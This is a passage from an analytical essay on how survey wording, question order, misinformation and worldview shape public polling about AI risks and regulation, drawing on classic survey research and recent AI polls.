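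The headlines about existential threats made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who saw the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

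Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Even if films have made people afraid of extinction, it does not seem to be most people's main concern.

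However, five headlines are little exposure compared with years of films and news. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry about all of them at once, whereas a regulator with limited staff has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. A public consultation could hide harms too. If the organisers wrote ten questions about losing control of AI and none about biased decisions, people who cared equally about both would appear to care only about the first.

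## When does an AI poll record a real opinion?

In a study published in 1980 by the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues, interviewers asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act. About a third gave an opinion, although no such Act existed. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Some of the people who answered may have done so according to how much they trusted the government, rather than bluffing, since the Act's name suggests a law about government. Their answers were still non-attitudes, because nobody can have held a view on the Act before the interview.

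Real proposals can be almost as obscure. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI, 2025), a think tank, asked Americans about a bill to make the national AI Safety Institute permanent. The question listed what the bill would provide, such as testing facilities and prize competitions, but no costs or objections. 47% supported the bill, 16% opposed it and 38% were not sure. Few respondents can have heard of the bill before, so the 47% mostly reflects how people react to a favourable description and is a poor guide to what they would think after hearing from an opponent.

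A pollster could measure how often people give opinions on laws they know nothing about by adding an invented AI law to a list of real ones. If 30% of respondents gave an opinion on the invented law, a similar figure for a real but obscure law would be very little evidence that people had real opinions about it.

### Opinions that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to non-attitudes in a 1964 essay, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

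If a share s of people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random, the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so only 30% would have a real opinion.

On one question, about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been changing their minds over time, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group had stable opinions on this issue and the rest answered more or less at random.

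Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with real opinions look just as unstable. Someone asked twice whether the government should restrict "AI in medicine" might think of a chatbot the first time and a program that reads X-rays the second. Her answers could differ even though her views on both products stayed the same.

John Zaller offered a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer a survey from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose Maria knows six reasons to slow AI down and four to speed it up. If she answers from the first reason that comes to mind, and each is equally likely to come first, she has a 60% chance of saying "slow down". Asked on two separate occasions, she would give the same answer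 only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so Converse's test would barely distinguish her from someone who answered by tossing a coin.

The wording of the question can also influence which reasons she thinks of. If a mention of China made each of her four reasons for speed twice as likely to come to mind, her chance of saying "slow down" would fall to 6 ÷ (6 + 8), or 43%, even though she had learned nothing new about China. Without that mention, if she had time to recall five different reasons and go with the majority, her chance of saying "slow down" would be about 74%, so a little reflection would bring her answer closer to the balance of what she believes.

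### Agreeing, order and forced choice

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the effects of wording in the 1970s with split-ballot experiments, which give random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Because the halves are random, a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

In one experiment, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of another group agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame. The two groups should have had similar views, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they saw. This tendency to agree whatever the content is called acquiescence.

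Some AI polls may have the same problem. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* describes an October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov in which 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could not control it. So at least 24% gave that answer to both. That is hard to explain unless some people took "somewhat likely" to include chances below one in two, or tended to answer "likely" to anything.

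One remedy is to reverse some of the statements. The AIMS survey on AI and sentience did this by asking about both support for and opposition to regulation that slows AI down. However, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the survey did not vary its wording systematically, because of concerns about its length.

Even words that seem to be opposites can produce different results. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 28% of people wanted the government to forbid speeches against democracy, but about 44% said it should not allow them, probably because "forbid" sounds harsher. Behaviour rules often concern what a chatbot may do, so support for a ban on romantic role-play might be lower if people were asked whether developers should forbid it than if they were asked whether developers should allow it.

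An order effect occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. In 1980, about 55% of Americans said reporters from Communist countries should be allowed to work in the United States when that question came first. The figure rose to about 75% when people had just been asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, presumably because they wanted to be fair. Asking whether China should let foreigners inspect its AI laboratories could have the same effect on a later question about inspecting American ones.

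Pollsters can avoid acquiescence with a forced choice, which makes people pick one of two or more alternatives. But this format can force an answer from someone who has no opinion or wants some of each. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how researchers use surveys on AI, warns that a survey can suggest a simple trade-off between benefits and risks when there is more to consider. People may also choose the first acceptable answer to save effort, which survey researchers call satisficing.

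### How many people fear extinction?

In Searchlight's August 2025 survey, 12% of Americans named human extinction among their concerns when they picked from a list. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, respondents were asked about each danger separately, and 33% called extinction a high risk. Because the question formats differed, these figures don't by themselves show that fear of extinction almost tripled.

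However, the 21-point difference combines the effects of the question and of 14 months of news, including the agent break-in and the companies' warnings. A person choosing from a list compares extinction with more immediate worries, such as losing her job, but if she rates each danger separately, she can call all of them high risks. These polls alone can't separate the two effects. Pollsters would have to ask each question of a different random half of the same sample. If the list still produced 12%, the news would have had little effect on answers to that question.

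Two other polls show how much the form could matter. One is the Yahoo/YouGov poll, conducted only two months after Searchlight's. The research firm Public First conducted the other for Politico in September 2026, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes it.

| Poll | What people had to do | Result for human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Searchlight, August 2025 | Pick concerns from a list | 12% named it |
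| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Judge how likely it is that AI "will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Choose a level of risk | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Rate each danger separately | 33% high risk |

The first two polls differ by 41 points, about twice the gap that might look like a trend. Their questions measure different things, since someone can think extinction somewhat likely and still worry more about her job. But opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in two months.

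The last two polls agree fairly well. In the Politico poll, 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain", and 33% chose "high risk" in the other poll a few weeks later. Adding those who chose "moderate" gives a majority of 63%, so journalists could report the same answers as a minority or a majority view.

Even fewer people mention AI when they have to think of the danger themselves. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI in earlier open-ended surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory. Those surveys took place before August 2024, so their date may also explain part of the difference.

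Asking for a number doesn't remove the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, it gave examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

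The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Either way, most of these people can't have had a definite probability in mind. Under the earlier inequality, the same person could support a costly precaution using the first estimate of p and reject it using the second.

### Safety or a lead over China?

Several polls have made Americans choose between safety and competition. They include Searchlight's survey, the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, one described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and one of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026). Caution won in all four, but by very different margins:

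| Poll | The choice | Caution | Competition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight, August 2025 | Safety or competition | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | Almost none |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead? | 43% | 33% | 23% |
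| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% | 4% |

The Napolitan result was probably closer because the question attached a danger to each option. People in the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls could choose "careful" or "safe and responsible" development, which few people would object to, without considering the possible drawbacks of strict rules.

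Mentioning rival countries seems to affect poll results less than one might expect. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% preferred slower progress to rapid progress that risked mistakes. That share is close to the results in the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls.

Searchlight also offered a more extreme choice, between no further progress in AI and no regulation of it, and 36% of respondents were unsure. Many of them may have had a clear opinion that neither option matched, such as wanting AI companies to keep making progress under strict rules. So an "unsure" answer can result from a bad question as well as from a missing opinion.

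In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked separate questions about slowing AI development and competing with China. Most people wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if the United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China, or if the two countries agree to slow down together. But the answers don't show what people would want if slowing down meant losing the lead.

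In the AP-NORC poll from later that month, slightly under half thought it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, according to the Los Angeles Times, compared with the eight in ten who said this about human control of AI. Respondents could have called both very important, so this is good evidence that the preference for safety doesn't depend on a forced choice. How much people would give up for safety is much less certain.

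One survey tested this by adding costs to its questions. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes the survey of 2,036 people for Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Participants rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then reconsidered them with explicit costs, such as higher taxpayer spending or legal liability for companies. Finally, they chose between competing positions.

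Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when people considered that it would require the United States to give up some control. By contrast, Fathom reports that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained top priorities even when the trade-offs were spelled out.

A person who changes her answer when she learns of a trade-off might already have had a real opinion. She may value cooperation but value national control more, and she had no reason to mention control when first asked. Her second answer is usually more useful to anyone writing a rule, provided the trade-off is real.

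### Experiments on wording

When two polls produce different results, there is always some doubt about whether the wording, the date or the sample caused the difference. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but there are few on AI, and their results are mixed.

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human-like language had little or no effect on people's views, although articles about catastrophic risks did change them. The researchers excluded 85 of their 900 participants for scoring below seven out of nine on a reading test, so the rest had paid attention to the articles. People who skim a poll might be influenced more by a striking phrase.

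In the experiments reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), the choice between such terms affected how complex people thought a decision-making system was and how much they trusted it. A consultation on "AI" in hospitals might therefore get different answers from one on "computer programs", even if both were about the same software.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a choice experiment to study preferences between safety and innovation. Each participant chooses between two proposed regulations. The proposals vary at random in their aim (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms), and where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

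Researchers can then compare how often people choose proposals with each aim. If people chose 60% of the proposals aimed at safety and 40% of those aimed at innovation, the difference would be 20 percentage points. Acquiescence can't produce this difference, because respondents can't agree with every proposal.

People with no opinion can pick at random, which favours neither aim and makes the overall difference smaller. If a third of the participants chose at random, a difference of 20 points overall would mean a difference of 30 points among the others (20 ÷ ⅔). The method therefore tends to understate the difference among people with real preferences. It doesn't show which individuals had a preference, or whether their preferences depend on false beliefs about what AI does.

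### Asking the same people again

Researchers could apply Converse's test to opinions about AI using the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel of about 1,300 Americans, interviewed in two rounds about four months apart. The centre's report gives the overall results for each round, with breakdowns by party, age and use of AI.

Overall poll results can stay the same while individuals change their answers. If support for a rule was 60% in both rounds, it may be that nobody switched sides, or that 24% of people switched from support to opposition and another 24% switched the other way. We would expect the second result if everyone answered at random, with a 60% chance of support each time. Telling the two cases apart requires matching each person's answers across rounds.

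Such a table would be particularly useful for narrow behaviour rules. More people have probably thought about whether AI will take their jobs than about whether a chatbot should reveal its system prompt, and they might well give the same answer about jobs four months later. If only half of respondents gave the same answer both times to an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a developer would have little reason to follow the majority.

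But stable answers aren't always well informed. A man who has believed for years that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will probably want the same rule each time a pollster asks. His opinion is real, but it is based on a false premise that repeating the question would not reveal.

### Naming a risk and describing a product

People's judgements of AI can also depend on whether a survey names a danger or describes a product that might involve it. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 people, nearly all of them students, to rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as "privacy", from 1 to 5. Participants also rated the riskiness of ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits, without being told which danger each was meant to illustrate.

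Ratings averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the scenarios. The paper also gives 3.10 for the scenarios, but the individual scenario ratings fit the lower figure. For privacy, the average fell from 3.98 to 3.14. For psychological effects, it fell from 3.63 to 2.38 when the scenario was an assistant that managed tasks and routines. The fall for bias was small enough to be due to chance.

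Yu and colleagues conclude that students know about the risks in general but often fail to recognise them in practice. That is plausible, but the lower ratings could also be sensible. Someone can be very concerned about privacy and still think a particular smart-home assistant is only moderately risky. The psychological dangers of AI include emotional dependence on a chatbot, which is much more alarming than using a calendar program.

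The averages also suggest that not every group showed the gap. Computer science students rated the named risks about 4.0 and the scenarios about 3.1, while the 23 participants from outside computer science and data science rated both about 3.1. This second group is too small for a firm conclusion, but its ratings are a reason not to assume that the general public would show the same gap as computing students.

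A survey meant to inform a rule about a chatbot's behaviour should probably describe what the chatbot would do, since the rule would change that. Researchers could then name the danger and repeat the question. If respondents became much more worried, they might have overlooked the danger at first, or the name might have made them think of something worse than the behaviour described.

### Do sponsors get different answers?

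Organisations that campaign on AI pay for many of these polls, and they could choose wording that favours their cause. A fair comparison with other polls would need both to ask the same question at about the same time, which rarely happens. But on whether to put safety or competition first, the think tank Searchlight got much the same result as the media polls. Among people who took a side, 82% chose caution in its survey, compared with about 80% in the Fox News poll and 76% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

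The polls differ somewhat more on slowing AI down. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of respondents in a July 2023 AIPI poll wanted to slow development and 8% wanted to speed it up, and notes that the institute favours a cautious approach. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Among those who took a side, 90% were for slowing down in the first poll and 81% in the second. The three years between the polls or the change of wording could easily account for this nine-point difference.

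Whether a poll asks about slowing AI development or pausing it seems to affect the results more than who sponsors it. In the Politico poll, taken within a week of the Reuters/Ipsos one, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, so only 61% of those who took a side supported a pause. Very few people in any of the polls on AI's pace called it too slow. The preference for slower development appears under many wordings and sponsors, but majority support for a pause is much less certain.

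Americans' general feelings about AI also vary with the question asked. In Fathom's survey, 40% of people were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. In AIPI's 2023 poll, 62% were mostly or somewhat concerned and only 21% were excited. Opinion may have changed between these surveys, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 18% who expected a positive one. People can be excited about an AI tool they use and pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, so no single figure here shows whether Americans are for or against AI.

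A poll's sponsor may influence the choice of questions more than the answers. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a group campaigning against a federal ban on state AI laws. About eight in ten Democrats and independents, and 74% of Republicans, agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, may have raised those figures, though distrust of AI companies is also widespread in other polls.

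The same poll found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to fight the ban. That question is closer to Bishop's invented Act, since many respondents may never have heard of the proposal. Some probably had a view on whether states should regulate AI. Others may have answered based on their opinion of technology companies or the Republican Party, and would have answered differently if the question had begun with the cost of complying with 50 sets of state rules.

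## Does correcting a false belief change what people want from AI?

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might still want the same rules after learning that it doesn't. Her misconception distorts public input only if she would have answered differently without it. In the earlier example, Ruth and Joan both overestimated how often a chatbot's advice about medicines does serious harm, but learning the correct figure would change only Ruth's view of the rule.

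To find out how many people are like Ruth, researchers can compare what informed and uninformed people want, or give people facts and see whether their answers change. Little of this work concerns AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a seven-country experiment in which people generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies, but it also says that researchers know surprisingly little about how perceptions of AI's risks shape the regulation people want. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from other subjects.

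### Estimating what an informed public would want

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had all been well informed. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Althaus made similar estimates for policy questions from national surveys in 1988 and 1992. Their method, simulated informed opinion, needs a survey that records what people want, how much they know, and traits such as age, income and party.

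Suppose a poll asks 1,000 people, 100 of them software engineers, whether chatbots should refuse all medical questions. It also gives them a quiz about AI. A researcher finds that this formula fits the answers best (all figures are invented):

support = 0.70 − 0.20 × K − 0.10 × E − 0.20 × K × E

K is a person's quiz score, from 0 to 1, and E is 1 for engineers and 0 for everyone else. The last term is an interaction, which allows knowledge to have a larger effect on engineers than on other people. Here, raising the score from 0 to 1 lowers support by 40 points among engineers and 20 points among everyone else.

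The researcher then sets everyone's K to 1, leaves their jobs unchanged and calculates support again:

| Group (all figures invented) | Average quiz score | Support in the poll | Predicted support with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers | 0.80 | 28% | 20% |
| 900 others | 0.25 | 65% | 50% |
| Everyone | 0.31 | 61% | 47% |

Most people in the poll support the rule, but it would lose its majority if everyone knew the quiz answers. Counting only the people who already got full marks would give a third result. If that group had 40 engineers and 20 non-engineers, about 30% of it would support the rule, mostly because two-thirds of the group would be engineers.

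Bartels estimated that sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Althaus found that surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society because most people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. Both results suggest that uninformed people's mistakes don't cancel out.

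The method's main weakness is that people aren't informed at random. Those who do well on a quiz about AI may have read about it because they enjoy new technology, and their enthusiasm could also make them dislike restrictions. If the survey doesn't measure enthusiasm, the formula will count its effect as an effect of knowledge. If enthusiasm accounted for half of the apparent effect in the example, teaching everyone the quiz answers would lower support only to 54%, still a majority.

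The results also depend on whether the researcher allows information to affect groups differently. Bartels later examined the American tax cuts of 2001, found that better-informed people viewed them more negatively, and attributed the public's support to "simple ignorance". Other political scientists reanalysed the data, allowing the effect of information to differ between conservatives and liberals, and found that better-informed conservatives supported the tax cuts more than less-informed conservatives did. Bartels's conclusion had depended on assuming that information would move everyone in the same direction.

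Another problem is deciding which knowledge matters. Bartels relied on interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed, which are a reasonable guide to interest in politics but not to knowledge of a particular policy. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) showed that measures of general knowledge miss much of the effect of specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or falling. Someone could get full marks on a quiz about how language models work without knowing how often the models' medical advice injures people, and the injury rate would matter much more for the rule in the example.

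### Telling people the facts

Experiments that give facts to randomly chosen people avoid the problem of hidden differences. Gilens ran such experiments within surveys and also compared people who already differed in what they knew. Some people changed their views on prison spending when they learned that crime had been falling, or on foreign aid when they learned how little of the federal budget went to it. Many Americans held opinions they would not have held if they had known such facts.

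Other corrections have had much less effect. In the 1990s, researchers gave some Illinois residents a list of accurate facts about welfare, such as how many families received it and how much they were paid. Their views on welfare policy were almost the same as those of people given no facts. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found something similar in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, but learning the true number did little to change their attitudes to immigration.

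The Illinois researchers got a different result when they made the correction harder to ignore. They asked people to estimate welfare's share of the federal budget and name the share they would prefer, then told some of them that the real figure was about 1%. Those who learned the figure became more supportive of welfare spending. Many had just named a preferred share well above 1%, so they could see that the government was spending less than they wanted.

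A fact seems more likely to change someone's view of a policy when it bears directly on what the policy does. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko and her colleagues gave Americans information about inequality, which greatly increased their concern about it but only slightly changed which taxes and benefits they wanted. Telling them how few estates pay the estate tax, however, doubled support for it. People who had opposed the tax because they expected their own families to pay it no longer had that reason.

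This suggests that telling people a chatbot's model predicts one token at a time would change few preferences by itself. Explaining that there is no stored entry for the company to correct might change more, at least among people who want companies to correct wrong answers within a day.

A person's false belief may have shaped her preference even if correcting it doesn't change what she wants. Ruth puts the chance of serious harm at one in 2,000 and would change her mind about the medicines rule only if she thought the chance was below one in 10,000. If a researcher told her that the true figure was one in 5,000, she would still support the rule. The researcher might wrongly conclude that she would support it whatever the risk, when a larger correction would have changed her mind. She might also keep her view because she doesn't trust the new figure. Researchers can check this by asking her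 both what she believes and what she wants after giving her the figure.

### Experiments and events about AI

The political scientist Baobao Zhang measured both beliefs and policy preferences in three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*. She told American workers how automation had already affected jobs and how advances in AI and robotics might affect them in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade.

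This is good evidence that people can change their beliefs about AI without changing the policies they want. But people have many reasons for their views on immigration and welfare, and may have held those views for decades. They are less likely to have a settled view on whether a chatbot should name its sources, so a single fact could make more of a difference.

Beliefs changed more after a public talk about AI, but the evidence that the talk caused the change is weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, runs an institute that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

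In both surveys, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people the researchers could match across the two surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

People who had heard little about the subject changed most:

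| Previous familiarity with arguments about AI risk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. The experts were also self-described. The pattern among the other groups is clearer, and it makes sense that people would respond more to arguments they hadn't heard before.

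People's answers changed over the evening, but the study can't show that they learned anything true. It had no comparison group that answered the questions without hearing the talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a plainly worried author, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would be about four points instead of six.

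The audience was also far from typical. Its average estimate was already about 50% before the talk, while the median was 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell whether the talk brought people closer to it. Kestin and Soares call the changes "belief updates" partly because people also became more confident, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident in a mistake.

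The survey gives little indication of whether the change in beliefs affected what people wanted, because nearly everyone already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Someone who already thinks there is a 50% chance of losing everything has enough reason to support almost any precaution, so raising that estimate to 57% should make little difference. An audience whose initial estimates were 1% or 2% would provide a better test, especially if the organisers asked about particular rules and randomly assigned people to answer before or after the talk.

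### Do people fear AI because they don't understand it?

In a 2024 study by Sangwon Lee and others, people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see more risk in AI, as did people with more education or a greater interest in politics. Brauner and colleagues cite the study as evidence against the assumption that the public would worry less about a technology if it knew more. People who develop or promote a technology often make this assumption, which social scientists call the knowledge deficit model. A habit of thinking critically about technology could explain both the better-informed participants' knowledge and their concern.

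The same review cites studies that fit the model better. Keeley Crockett and others compared computer science students with the general public and concluded that education helps increase trust in AI and reduce perceived risk. Ekaterina Novozhilova and others found that people trusted AI more if they were more familiar with it and more competent with technology. These results don't necessarily conflict with Lee's, since studying computer science isn't the same as knowing about ChatGPT, and trusting AI isn't the same as thinking it safe.

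*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those who knew more about AI.

The studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its work unchanged). Students with ten more correct answers typically rated their intended use about half a point lower. The result was still significant without the 42% of students who failed an attention check. In another study, of 401 adults, people who knew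 less about AI reported using it more, even after the researchers allowed for differences in general knowledge.

Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, particularly when it does something that appears to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. But for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, people who knew more about AI were more willing to hand the task to it.

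In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, but they were also more afraid of its effect on humanity and thought it less capable. Someone can be impressed by a chatbot, use it every day and still fear what AI will do to the world. The result on fear supports the knowledge deficit model, while Lee's result on risk counts against it. Both are correlations, so neither shows what would happen if people learned more.

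These findings suggest that knowledge could affect B in the earlier inequality, the value of what a restriction takes away, as well as p, the chance of harm. Suppose a man values a companion chatbot because he thinks it understands him. If he learned that it can write sympathetic replies without feeling sympathy, he might enjoy it less and have less reason to oppose a restriction. Another man might learn the same thing, value the conversations just as much and still oppose the restriction. Explaining how chatbots work could therefore increase support for one rule and reduce support for another, depending on which belief the explanation changes and how much that belief matters to people.

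### When knowledge divides people

Giving people the same facts can also increase their disagreement. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found this in a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small materials, which most Americans then knew little about. Among participants who received almost no information, those who favoured free enterprise and established authority judged the balance of risks and benefits about the same as those who favoured equality and collective action. Other participants read a short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits, and in that group the supporters of free enterprise and authority were much more optimistic than the supporters of equality and collective action.

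Kahan found a similar pattern in a 2012 survey of 1,540 Americans about climate change. People who did better on tests of science and mathematics were not more worried on average. Higher scores went with somewhat more worry among people who favoured equality and less worry among those who favoured free enterprise, so the two groups differed most at the highest scores.

Kahan argues that people use their knowledge to defend the views of the groups they belong to. Critics reply that people who trust different sources can reach different conclusions from the same facts without reasoning badly. If either is right, explaining a technology more clearly won't always make people agree about it.

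Whether this happens with AI may depend on how political the subject has become. For *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people in Taiwan and found that political ideology had only a limited influence on how beneficial they thought AI was. For AI designed for particular tasks, knowledge and science news mattered more. But Wen and Chen expect ideology to matter more as people use AI for more things. In the United States, Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious in YouGov's September 2026 poll.

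A fact sheet could raise support for a rule among Democrats and lower it by as much among an equal number of Republicans. Total support would stay the same, and a pollster who looked only at that figure would conclude that the facts had changed nobody's mind.

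## When is a lay judgement of risk a mistake, and when is it a different value?

When people learn a fact and still want the same rule, a regulator has to decide whether their view rests on a mistake or a value. Legal scholars and psychologists have argued about this for more than 30 years, mostly over pollution and nuclear power.

### Correcting the public's fears

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued that public alarm made the government spend heavily on small dangers and neglect larger ones. In one of his examples, a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire had been mostly cleaned up, and a child could have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small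 group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from political pressure, to set priorities across government.

Cass Sunstein made a similar case in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that frightened people often think about how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He wrote that governments should respond to "people's values, not to their blunders", and he thought cost-benefit analysis could separate the two.

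In such an analysis, scientists estimate the risk and economists estimate what people would pay to reduce it. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year for £90 more in annual pay (an invented figure). Between them, 100,000 such workers would receive an extra £9 million a year and suffer one extra death on average, so the analyst values preventing a death at £9 million. A rule that saved ten lives a year would then be worth up to £90 million a year.

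This is more democratic than it may sound, because the values are supposed to come from ordinary people. But wages have the same weakness as Starr's accident statistics, since a worker may not know the risk or may have no other choice. Economists can instead ask people what they would pay for safety, but the biases that Sunstein wants to remove can influence the answers. Some respondents answer zero or name an absurdly large sum because they object to putting a price on safety. Analysts usually discard these answers, which excludes those respondents' values from the estimate.

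### A richer idea of risk

Slovic and Fischhoff don't deny that laypeople get numbers wrong, but they argue that people also care about consent, fairness, control and the possibility of catastrophe, as the psychometric studies found. A count of expected deaths leaves these out. In *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff complains that cost-benefit analysts seldom remind readers that their totals ignore how the costs and benefits are distributed. He adds that in many disputes people are really arguing about the benefits or political power, and the size of the risk is a side issue.

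Even counting deaths involves a value judgement. Bennett, in *Risky Business*, reports Slovic's argument that measuring a risk in lost years of life favours the young, who have more years to lose. Suppose a rule about heart drugs would prevent ten deaths among people with eight years left to live, and a rule about party drugs would prevent three deaths among people with 60 years left. The heart-drug rule would save more lives, but the party-drug rule would save 180 years of life compared with 80. Two experts could agree on all these facts and still recommend different rules.

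Bennett also describes the "white male effect". In an American survey in the early 1990s, Slovic and others found that white men rated hazards from nuclear waste to street drugs as less threatening than white women and people of other races did. Melissa Finucane and others later found the same pattern among 1,204 adults. Lack of education doesn't seem to fully explain it, because female scientists also saw more risk than male scientists in several hazards. Finucane suggests that white men feel more in control of the dangers they face. That feeling might make them complacent, or they might really be safer, so the effect doesn't show whose estimates are better.

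People can disagree about whether a risk is worth taking even when they agree on how likely the harm is. The philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin imagines two people who both put the chance of a fatal accident at 0.9, but only one of them thinks the risk is worth taking.

### Do risk judgements express a worldview?

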